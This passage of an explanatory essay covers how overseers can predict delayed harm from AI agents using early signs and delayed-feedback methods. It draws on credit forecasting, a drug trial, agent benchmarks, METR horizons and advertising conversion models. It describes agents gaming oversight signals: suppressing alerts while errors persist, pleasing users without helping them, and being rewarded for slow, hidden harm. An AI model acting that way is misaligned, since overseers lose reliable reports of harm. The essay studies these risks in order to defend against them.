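Missed payments give lenders early signs of a bad debt, because a borrower usually misses one payment, then a second, then a third before defaulting. In 1962 Richard Cyert, Justin Davidson and Gerald Thompson showed how to forecast bad debts by treating the number of missed payments as a series of stages. The lender uses past accounts to estimate the chance that an account in one stage will move to each of the others within a month, then applies those chances repeatedly to today's accounts.

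Suppose three missed payments count as a default, and the monthly chances are as follows.

| Stage now | Up to date next month | One payment behind | Two behind | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 95% | 5% | – | – |
| One payment behind | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Two behind | 20% | – | 20% | 60% |

An account that is one payment behind can't default next month. It has a 20% chance of falling two behind, and then a 60% chance of defaulting the month after, so its chance of defaulting within two months is 20% × 60%, or 12%. To default within three months, it can either stay one behind in the first month (20%) and default within the next two (12%), or fall two behind in the first month (20%) and default within the next two (72%). Its three-month chance is therefore 20% × 12% + 20% × 72%, or 16.8%. The same calculation gives 0.6% for an up-to-date account and 74.4% for one that is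 two behind. If a lender has 900 accounts up to date, 80 one behind and 20 two behind, it can expect about 34 defaults in the next three months, although none has happened yet.

This forecast assumes that once the current stage is known, the account's history and the year of the loan make no difference, which is Prentice's condition again. This assumption often fails, since a borrower who has just caught up after missing two payments is probably a worse risk than one who has never missed any. Lenders can partly correct for this by adding stages, such as "up to date, but recently behind".

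An overseer could define similar stages for agent actions, such as no problem, an alert, a user complaint and an outage. But many harms from agents skip the early stages. A forecast based on these stages would have classed Microsoft's gateway fix as "no problem" until the day of the outage.

### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs saved lives. Every patient first tried a drug, and only those whose irregular beats it suppressed could enter the main trial. Researchers then randomly gave each of them the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991, after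 an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Patients | Deaths from irregular heartbeat | Other heart deaths | Other deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 43 | 17 | 3 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. A surrogate index built from earlier patients would have predicted the opposite, because the drugs reduced the irregular heartbeats that had marked patients as at risk. But the drugs could also trigger a fatal rhythm, and a count of everyday irregular beats did not capture that danger. A patient who had few irregular beats because of a drug was therefore in more danger than one who had few without it.

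An agent could produce the same pattern by adding code that catches every error and keeps running. There would be fewer alerts, but the errors might continue to corrupt data.

### Stopping agent runs before they finish

Early predictions about agents can be very accurate when the outcome will come soon and many similar agents have already been tested. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to cut the cost of benchmarks, which can reach hundreds or thousands of dollars per agent. They collected more than 21,000 completed runs and trained two classifiers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The classifiers re-score a run after every step, using signs such as repeated edits, error messages and the time since the last test. When either is confident enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

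In each test, Shi and colleagues left one agent out of the training data and then predicted its results. For TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work, they also removed every run that shared the agent's model or its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Benchmark | Agents | Steps saved | Correct predictions among stopped runs | Rank correlation with full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
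| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 16 | 26.0% | 95.0% | 0.991 |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 37 | 24.6% | 89.4% | 0.959 |
| TerminalBench, unseen scaffold | 37 | 12.7% | 91.8% | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon (use of many tools) | 22 | 23.0% | 96.6% | 0.994 |

The ranking of agents hardly changed, and each agent's measured success rate moved by only one or two percentage points on average. This is strong evidence that early signs can replace complete runs for routine comparisons during development. But the accuracy figures cover only the runs the system stopped, which were 35% of those on SWE-bench Verified. It let the rest finish, so it never had to predict how the difficult ones would end.

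Failure was easier to predict than success. The last three rows use only the failure classifier because the success classifier was unreliable outside SWE-bench Verified. On TerminalBench, its best precision at a useful number of stops was about 83% for unseen models. Precision was lower for unseen scaffolds, between 61% and 77% in most settings. A new scaffold changes how a run unfolds, so signs learned from older agents mean something different. The surrogate index has the same weakness when old harm rates no longer apply.

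Lower confidence thresholds save more steps but make scores less accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 increased the share of steps saved from 26.0% to 63.4%, and the average error in an agent's score from 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for published scores. Their system needs completed runs on the same benchmark, so it can't help with a new kind of task.

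EarlyEval's main limitation for an overseer is that it predicts the benchmark result at the end of the run rather than what happens afterward. In one example, an agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 of 45, and the final patch passed the tests. A prediction of success at step 23 would have been correct even if the patch had caused an outage three months later. Predicting test results early does little to help an overseer foresee late harm if the tests themselves are a poor guide to it.

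### Ninety days at a wholesale buying desk

A test can instead run long enough for the agent to face the consequences of its actions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, which simulates 90 days of buying fresh produce for a wholesaler. Each morning the agent reads sales records and supplier offers, places orders, and decides whether to buy emergency stock locally for restaurant customers whose orders it can't otherwise fill. Local stock costs about two and a half times the wholesale price, so leaving an order short looks cheaper that day. But in two-thirds of the tasks, customers who receive short deliveries order less in later weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce those customers' order volume by two-thirds.

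Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs by 16 models. A fixed buying rule earned an average of $6,412 per run. Only three models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, did better, averaging $7,275 to $7,749. A scripted expert that protected every customer from the first day earned $10,795.

A closer study of nine models covered 323 runs in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 runs (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In only 12 (3.7%), the model both wrote this and protected all six customers within three days. Grok 4.7 noted the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time. The 3.7% excludes models that had already protected their customers. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had full protection and GPT-6 Astra had 93.5%, so some models avoided the problem without having to diagnose it.

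These runs suggest that an agent's notes give an overseer only a weak early sign of what it will do. In 107 of the 136 cases where models wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. In 50 other cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote after a long shortage that it should order more, but it did so in only eight. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes with the orders the notes called for, the value of the business at the end of the run rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

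### Losses that fall after the last day

In a 90-day test, an agent could raise its score by neglecting customers in the final weeks, so the grader in SMB Bench deducts a reserve for sales the business will lose after the last day. If earlier shortfalls have shrunk a customer's orders, the grader deducts 30% of the price of the missing orders over the next 28 days. A restaurant that now orders $500 less a week would add about $600 to the reserve (4 × $500 × 30%). The grader also writes off stock that the business can't sell before it spoils and sets money aside for pending refunds.

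The reserve can be large. In one run, the open model Qwen3.8-27B misread a single customer order and switched off protection 31 times over days 73 and 74. The resulting shortages added $4,177 to the reserve, in a run that lost $13,913 overall. Without the reserve, the score would have left out most of what happened to those customers after day 90. But the reserve is a prediction that covers only four weeks, so it is too small for a customer who never comes back.

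### Better daily scores and worse quarters

Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a buying agent on a daily proxy, a score for each morning's decision about how many onions to reorder. Training reliably raised the score, but the value of the business fell over the full 90 days, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. They do not report how much the value fell.

The daily score left out how one order affects others. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, old stock spoils when new stock arrives, and every purchase draws on the same cash. The proxy rewarded large orders for a single item, and in early prototypes the warehouse refused up to 306 cases of produce per run because it had no room.

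They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on complete runs that started from mornings late in the quarter and continued to day 89. In a store it had not seen, the trained model reversed its customer protection once per run on average, down from 5.8 times, and the number of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from three of 12 to one. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The model did protect customers more consistently, but that consistency wasn't a dependable surrogate for profit because the model bought expensive emergency stock to achieve it.

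### A company run for 50 days or 500

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents over a longer period, with each running a simulated software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. Research takes weeks to bring benefits, and poor service drives customers away later. Of 16 models, only Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million) finished their best run above the starting balance. A simple set of rules, which the researchers had tuned on the simulation, reached $15.8 million.

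Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, and every model finished with less money than it started with. The long test separated three models from the rest by whether they made money, but the short test could not separate any. A new company normally spends before it earns, so a loss after 50 days may reflect either bad management or sensible investment.

However, the 50-day runs don't show how the 500-day runs stood on day 50. The agents in the 50-day runs knew they would be scored on their cash on day 50, so their best strategy was different. To learn how well day 50 predicts day 500, a researcher would have to compare each long run's cash balance on day 50 with its final balance.

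Later readings can also mislead. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one simulation, but its best completed run ended with $33,260. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs. Each model had only three runs, so even the final results are a rough guide to what it would usually do.

Forecasting skill may be a better early sign than cash. Each week the agents predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. This comparison covers only five models, chosen after their results were known, so forecasting skill has yet to be validated as a surrogate by testing it on new models.

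### Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An overseer usually needs much higher reliability and would like to calculate the horizon at that level from the 50% figure.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do this. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, failing any one of them fails the task, and the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human work. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *T*₅₀ as its half-life:

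success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀).

Doubling the length squares the chance of success. Solving for the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and Ord treats the difference as noise.

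Other measurements fell further below the prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced these horizons, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies they should be about three times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, while the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. Part of this gap comes from the curve METR fitted. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, closer to the formula's new prediction of 2.9 hours.

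Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*), where *λ* sets the scale. A *κ* of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a smaller *κ* gives a hazard that falls as a task goes on. Every AI model had a *κ* below 1. *κ* was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant hazard. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

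| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull with *κ* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% |

The two agree at ten hours by design but differ about 17-fold at 99%. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's does, yet Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

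### Does an agent get safer as a task goes on?

The risk of failure can appear to fall over time across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. Overall success is 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. The apparent hourly risk therefore falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because easy tasks make up a growing share of those that haven't failed.

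Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it undermines the later conclusion. METR's curve, and any Weibull curve with *κ* below 1, could come from tasks that each have a constant or even a rising hazard. METR's data suggest that tasks of equal length differ a great deal. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third.

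Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. In the example, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², or 53%, which equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. With a constant hazard, the matching task is always twice as long. If the hazard fell within tasks, the matching task would be more than twice as long, and if it rose, less than twice as long.

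In METR's data, Zhao found no model clearly on the "more than twice" side, and so no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. In an older data release, results for the five strongest models suggested a rising hazard. In a newer release, the main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR doesn't test one task at several lengths, so an apparent rise may only mean that the time people take understates how hard long tasks are for agents.

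Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly, using nine older models and artificial tasks. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this drop as a rising chance of failure per step. A constant chance could also produce it, because agents rarely recovered from a mistake and the figure for the last third includes steps taken after one.

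Extrapolating from short tests can fail badly. In one task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. If the hazard per link were constant, it would succeed 0.87², or 76%, of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Each rate probably comes from about 15 runs, since all are multiples of one-fifteenth, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Mittal also projects 42% success at eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%, so the paper's projections for longer work are not usable.

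The constant hazard is still a reasonable first guess for tasks near the 50% horizon, but it is too uncertain to support a claim of 99% reliability or a move to tasks many times longer. To support either, an overseer has to test tasks of the intended length, running each several times.

### Monitoring proxies while outcomes are pending

In the first months after an overseer starts relying on early signs, there will be many signs but few outcomes. During this time, the overseer can check whether the agent's work still resembles the old records by comparing the types of task, the sizes of changes, and the rates of alerts and rework. If the share of payment tasks rises from 5% to 30%, for example, the old harm rates may no longer apply, and the overseer can learn this without waiting for outcomes.

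This kind of monitoring can't detect a change in how the signs relate to harm. In the surrogate index example, version C shows the same alerts and rework whether 4% or 8% of its other actions do harm, so the overseer can't use the signs alone to distinguish the two cases, however much data they collect.

Only outcomes can show how many apparently clean actions are faulty, so the overseer should follow a random sample of them to the end. The sample needs about 230 actions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a fault rate of 8% from one of 4%. In this example, the outcomes would take five months to appear, unless a thorough investigation could find the faults sooner. Until then, the overseer can limit how much it lets an agent do on the basis of early signs alone.

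### Checks before trusting an early sign

An overseer can make most of these checks with the records of retired versions.

1. *Prediction.* Estimate the harm rates from some retired versions and use them to predict the final harm of others. A sign that works only on the records used to choose it is probably a coincidence.
2. *Prentice's condition.* Compare actions with the same early signs across retired versions. If clean actions did harm 4% of the time under one version and 8% under another, the signs are missing something.
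3. *Direction.* Check whether the sign would have shown correctly which upgrades reduced harm. Each upgrade counts as only one test, however many actions it involved.
4. *Coverage.* List the harms that could happen without triggering the sign, and don't use it to approve actions that could cause them.
5. *Range.* Use the sign only for the kinds of task, length of task and scaffold on which it has been tested.
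6. *Influence.* Find out whether the agent can change the sign directly, and whether anyone has trained the agent on it.

The last check matters most, because training can make a sign unreliable even if it passed all the others. In version A's records, 200 of 1,000 actions triggered an alert, and 54 of those did harm, as did 46 of the other 800. Suppose the developer trains the agent to avoid alerts, and alerts fall to 100 in either case below. If the agent has learned to avoid the faults behind the alerts, the number of harmful actions falls from 100 to about 79. If it has only learned to keep faults from triggering alerts, the number stays at 100, and 73 of those actions trigger no alert. Rewarding immediate user ratings carries the same risk, since an agent can learn to please users without helping them.

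The overseer can guard against this by keeping at least one validated sign out of training and out of the agent's reach. For example, if alerts halve but colleagues rework the agent's changes as often as before, the fall in alerts is suspect. Repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on the reserved sign also trains on it, even if the agent never receives the score. After each round of training, the overseer therefore has to re-estimate the link between sign and harm from the newly trained agent's actions, which again means waiting for some of their outcomes.

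## Setting a reward before the outcome is known

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives each of an agent's actions a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of action more likely. The developer can seldom wait until an action's outcome is known before setting its reward. The simplest way to handle late harm is to check every action on a fixed date and reward those that have done no harm so far, but this can train an agent to do more harm.

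### What a 30-day review teaches

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. Action X eventually does harm 5% of the time, after 10 days on average. Action Y eventually does harm 10% of the time, after 90 days on average. Assume the delays are exponential, so pending harm has the same chance of appearing each day. The share of harm that has appeared by day *t* is then 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average delay. The reward is 1 if an action has done no harm by day 30 and 0 otherwise.

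| | Eventual harm | Average delay | Harm visible at 30 days | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 5% | 10 days | 4.8% | 0.952 |
| Action Y | 10% | 90 days | 2.8% | 0.972 |

Training favours Y because it earns the higher average reward, although it does twice as much harm. An agent that starts by choosing each action half the time does harm in 7.5% of its actions, and this rises to 10% once training has moved it entirely to Y. But the share of actions with harm visible at the 30-day reviews falls from 3.8% to 2.8%, so the overseer sees an apparent improvement. Y looks safer at any review before about day 62, and the developer can't calculate that date without knowing both delays.

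More generally, if *p* is the share of actions that eventually do harm and *F*(*t*) is the share of that harm that has appeared by day *t*, then

average reward = 1 − *p* × *F*(*t*).

Halving *F*(*t*) raises the reward as much as halving *p*. Rewarding "no harm yet" therefore selects for slow harm as well as for safety. Training strengthens whatever habits had shown no harm by the review date, even if the agent doesn't understand that date or intend to get around it. For example, a 30-day review would favour a coding agent that fills in a guess when it meets an unexpected value over one that stops with an error. Someone notices the error the same day, but nobody notices the guess until the quarterly accounts are wrong.

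The problem arises only when delays differ between the actions an agent can choose from. If harm appeared on the same schedule after every action, *F*(*t*) would be the same for all of them, and an early review would understate every harm rate by the same factor and still rank the actions correctly.

### Waiting produces accurate rewards for an old agent

A later review reduces the problem, but to see 95% of Y's harm, the developer has to wait about three times the average delay, or 270 days. By then the agent has probably changed, and the rewards are for choices it may no longer make.

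Online advertisers have studied this trade-off for over a decade. They want to predict conversions, which are purchases or other valuable steps that follow a click on an advertisement. According to *Display advertising* (2017), a conversion can happen anywhere from a few milliseconds to months after the click. Users' interests also change, so the prediction model needs recent data. In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe a choice between an up-to-date model and correct labels.

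Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging at Twitter. Twitter is an extreme case because new advertising campaigns start every hour. A developer whose agent does the same kinds of task for months would lose much less by waiting.

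### Provisional rewards

A developer can also give a provisional reward at once and correct it when more is known. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in a comment on her post *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022), which imagines a company training a powerful model on human feedback. Peter McCluskey had commented that a company in a hurry would prefer quick training, so the model would probably care mostly about near-term results. Cotra replied that the company could reward the model immediately with its best guess and "keep editing it later as more information comes in", so the reward for a one-hour episode could depend on much later events. McCluskey answered that this might make the model care about outcomes months away, which he thought was close to what would make it a major danger.

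Cotra described the procedure in a reply to another commenter, who posts as Not Relevant. The company rewards an action when it happens. If it later decides the reward was wrong, it changes the reward and runs the training update again. She added that a later negative update for the same situation and action effectively has the same result as changing the original reward. The exchange is about a hypothetical model, and neither Cotra nor the commenters tested the procedure.

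How well a provisional reward works depends on the first guess. Suppose the developer gives every clean action a provisional reward of 1 on day 30 and lowers it to 0 if harm appears later. About 0.2% of X actions and 7.2% of Y actions will need this correction. Half of the corrections for Y will arrive more than two months after the review, and until then training favours Y as before. If nobody discovers the harm, the developer never corrects the reward.

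A better first guess at the reward would subtract the estimated chance that harm is still to come. If that estimate is accurate, later corrections cancel out on average. Some actions that seemed clean turn out to be harmful and lose their reward, while the others gain a little as time passes without harm.

### Estimating harm and its delay together

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, introduced a way to estimate this chance. A user who has clicked an ad but not bought anything may never buy, or may need more time. Chapelle therefore estimates together whether the user will ever buy and how long a purchase takes. For an agent, the action corresponds to the click and harm to the purchase.

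Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that an action with features *x* eventually does harm, and let *λ*(*x*) be one divided by the average delay. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, restate the likelihood in a general form. With Chapelle's exponential delays, each action contributes one of two terms:

- harm after *d* days: *p*(*x*) × *λ*(*x*) × exp(−*λ*(*x*) × *d*)
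- no harm after *e* days: 1 − *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × exp(−*λ*(*x*) × *e*).

The second term adds the chance that the action is harmless to the chance that it is harmful but the harm has not appeared yet. The developer multiplies the terms for all actions and looks for the *p* and *λ* that maximize the product. One day without observed harm has little influence on *p*, because its term is close to 1 whether *p* is high or low.

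The second term also gives the chance that a clean action will still do harm:

*p* × exp(−*λe*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × exp(−*λe*)).

Suppose 10% of actions of a certain kind eventually do harm, after 60 days on average. Out of 1,000 such actions, 100 will do harm, about 39 of them in the first 30 days. Of the 961 that have done no harm by then, 61 still will, so 30 days without harm lower the chance of eventual harm from 10% to 6.3%. The chance is 3.9% after 60 days without harm and 0.6% after 180. The provisional reward at 30 days should therefore be 0.937 rather than 1.

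This corrects the ranking of X and Y. After 30 clean days, the chance of later harm is 0.3% for X and 7.4% for Y, so clean actions get a reward of 0.997 for X and 0.926 for Y. Actions that have already done harm get 0, which brings the average reward to 0.95 for X and 0.90 for Y, the same as if the developer had waited for every outcome.

But the calculation uses the true harm rates and delays, which are hard to learn from records of recent actions. If one kind of action does harm 10% of the time after an average of 90 days, and another does harm 20% of the time after an average of 180 days, then by day 30 harm will have appeared in 2.8% of the first kind and 3.1% of the second. Only a slight difference in how their curves bend separates the two, and that difference can be misleading if real delays aren't exponential.

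Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real advertising delays often don't follow an exponential distribution and can rise and fall in regular cycles. They build the hazard from many overlapping curves spaced along the time axis, whose heights depend on the advertisement and the user. On a real dataset, their model predicted conversions better than the exponential version. Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, add that delays differ between advertisers, are sometimes very long, and change over time.

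Harm from agents could be at least as irregular. A fault in the code that closes a company's annual accounts may cause no harm until the end of the year. Under an exponential model fitted only to quick harms, the action would look almost certainly safe by autumn. A flexible curve wouldn't help, because the records would contain no examples of year-end harm.

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a curve by treating the data as if they ended at an earlier deadline than the real one. They train a second model to predict which users who had not converted by the earlier deadline did so before the real one. In the invented example, March's batch had 990 clean actions at the end of March. By 30 June, 75 of these (7.6%) had done harm, so a developer could subtract 0.076 from the reward of a clean one-month-old action. If March's batch follows January's schedule, another 15 will do harm in July, and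 the correct figure is 9.1%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses conversions after the real deadline. In the example, the developer can get the 9.1% figure from January's batch only because that batch is old enough to show the later harms.

### Correcting "fake negatives"

Advertising systems that learn continuously often use a cruder method. They label every advertisement a failure as soon as it appears, and if the user responds later, they add a second copy labelled a success. Ktena and colleagues call the mistaken early labels fake negatives. If users eventually respond to 100 of 1,000 advertisements, the system trains on 1,000 failures and 100 successes, which gives a success rate of 9.1% instead of the true 10%.

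Weights can correct this. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives weights for systems that wait before labelling. With no wait, the weights reduce to 1 + *p* for a success and (1 − *p*) × (1 + *p*) for a failure, where *p* is the true probability of success. In the example, the 100 successes count as 110 and the 1,000 failures as 990, which gives the correct 10%. The system doesn't know *p*, so it uses its current prediction.

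Ktena and colleagues compared five training methods on Twitter's advertisements, two of which use weights of this kind to correct for fake negatives. In live tests of the best methods, revenue per thousand requests rose by 55% compared with training on the uncorrected labels. This is strong evidence that handling late labels matters in advertising, where a mistake does little harm and the system soon gets more data.

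The correction has a serious weakness for agents. At Twitter, a late success might come a minute, an hour or a day after the system showed the advertisement, so little has changed by then. If an agent's harms take three months to appear, the harms seen today come from a version that may no longer be in use. If use of the agent also doubles every month, today's harms come from one-eighth as many actions as the agent is now taking. A true harm rate of 10% then looks like about 1.2%, and the weights don't correct for that.

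### Outcomes that reverse

Some outcomes change after they have been recorded. Luo and colleagues study purchases on the Taobao shopping app that customers later return for a refund. Early figures leave out later purchases, which makes an advertisement look worse than it is, but they also leave out later refunds, which makes it look better.

An agent that answers customer support requests could show the same pattern. Suppose it resolves 80% of requests within a week, half of them by day three, and customers reopen a quarter of the resolved ones over the following month. The success rate is 40% on day three, close to 80% after a week, and 60% in the end, so a review on day three would underestimate the agent's final success rate and one on day seven would overestimate it.

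Luo and colleagues predict the two steps separately:

chance of a lasting purchase = chance of a purchase × (1 − chance of a refund after a purchase).

Predicting lasting purchases directly overestimated them by 24%, compared with 4% for the two-step version, when both used a simple training method. Both versions ranked users almost equally well, but the difference in overestimation matters because a reward depends on the size of the estimate as well as the ranking.

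Harm can also be undone, for example when an engineer restores files that an agent deleted. A developer who then reinstated the agent's full reward would be crediting the agent with the engineer's work, and training would no longer discourage the deletion. It is better to record the harm and the repair separately and count the repair in the agent's favour only if the agent made it.

### Judging a new policy from unfinished records

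A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Before letting a new policy act, a developer may want to estimate how safe it would be using only records of what an older policy did. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) gives two estimators for doing this when some of those records are unfinished.

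Let *π*₀ be the old policy and *π* the new one. For an action *a* in situation *x*, the ratio *w* = *π*(*a* given *x*)/*π*₀(*a* given *x*) measures how much more often the new policy would choose it. *G*(*t*) is the chance that an action of this kind has more than *t* days of follow-up. Let *I* be 1 if the record shows the action still free of harm after *t* days, and 0 if the action did harm or its follow-up ended sooner. The simpler estimate of the share of actions still harmless at *t* is

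average of *w* × *I*/*G*(*t*).

Dividing by *G*(*t*) is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting again. The new part is the multiplication by *w*, which adjusts for the change of policy.

Suppose the old policy chose X and Y 1,000 times each, and half the actions of each kind have 90 days of follow-up. At 90 days, 475 of these 500 X actions and 468 of these 500 Y actions are still clean. The new policy would choose X 90% of the time and Y 10%. Each clean X record therefore gets a weight of (0.9/0.5)/0.5 = 3.6, and each clean Y record gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. The new policy's estimated clean rate is (475 × 3.6 + 468 × 0.4)/2,000, or 94.9%, compared with 94.3% for the old policy.

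The naive version leaves out *G*(*t*). It treats the end of follow-up as if it were the event, so an action that someone watched for 30 clean days counts as harmful by day 90. Kubota and colleagues prove that its bias is the average, over the actions the new policy would take, of

*S*(*t*) × (*G*(*t*) − 1),

where *S*(*t*) is the true share of actions still harmless. The bias can never be positive. In the example, the naive estimate is 47.4%, half the correct one. This error makes an agent look too dangerous, whereas a "no harm yet" reward makes it look too safe.

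The second estimator adds a model *Ŝ* that predicts the share of harmless actions for each situation and action:

average of [*w* × (*I*/*G*(*t*) − *Ŝ*) + the average *Ŝ* of the actions *π* would choose].

It takes the model's prediction for the new policy and corrects it using the model's errors on the recorded actions. The result is unbiased if either *π*₀ or *Ŝ* is correct, which statisticians call double robustness. But *G* has to be correct in both cases, so an overseer who misjudges why records ended early can still get a biased estimate. Both estimators also require that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take.

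To train a policy, Kubota and colleagues use the corrected outcome as the reward. Each recorded action changes the policy in proportion to

*w* × *I*/*G*(*t*) × the gradient of log *π*(*a* given *x*),

where the gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. If half the actions have enough follow-up, a clean one earns a reward of 2. Harmful actions earn 0, and so do clean actions whose follow-up is too short. This is correct on average, but very noisy.

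The estimate gets much noisier as fewer actions have complete follow-up. For a single kind of action and no change of policy, the variance per record is *S*/*G* − *S*². If 90% of actions stay harmless, the variance is 0.09 when every action has complete follow-up, 0.99 when half do, and 8.19 when a tenth do. To match the precision of complete follow-up, the developer would need 11 times as many records in the half case and 91 times as many in the tenth case. When harm is rare, weighting the recorded harms works better than weighting the clean records, since detecting harm on day five takes only five days of follow-up. With half the actions fully observed, this lowers the variance from 0.99 to at most 0.19.

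### How much the correction helped

Kubota and colleagues first tested their estimators on simulated data with ten possible actions. They varied the sample from 500 to 10,000 records and the share of censored records from 10% to 50%. The naive estimators' bias did not shrink as the sample grew, while the corrected estimators became steadily more accurate. Policies trained with the correction also did better than those trained without it.

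They then built a partly artificial test from records of Starbucks's rewards app. The event was a customer's first purchase after an offer, and the aim was to make it happen sooner. They added censoring that depended on customers' age and income.

| Method | Mean squared error when judging a policy | Average time to purchase under the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by policy only | 216.7 | 39.6 |
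| Weighting by policy, with a prediction model | 190.1 | 39.1 |
| Correction for censoring | 11.8 | 39.4 |
| Correction for censoring, with a prediction model | 10.7 | 38.2 |

The correction made the evaluation errors about 18 times smaller but improved the trained policies much less. The best corrected policy shortened the time to purchase by only about 2% compared with the best uncorrected one, and the simpler correction made no clear difference. The correction probably matters more for evaluation than for training, because a policy only has to choose the better action, and it can often do so even when all the estimates are too low by a similar amount.

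Weighting cannot account for harm that occurs after the longest follow-up. If nobody has watched any action for more than 60 days, *G*(90) is zero, no record can be clean at 90 days, and the formula divides zero by zero. The prediction model could still produce a number for day 90, but it would be an extrapolation.

Weighting can't correct for an early review date either. With *t* set to 30 days, perfectly weighted estimates are 95.2% for X and 97.2% for Y. Both are accurate, but a developer who used them as rewards would still train the agent to choose Y.

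### From advertising to language-model agents

Chapelle's model, its successors and the fake-negative weights come from advertising, and the censoring weights come from medical statistics. None of the papers discussed here tested these methods on language-model agents. Three differences make it risky to assume the results will carry over.

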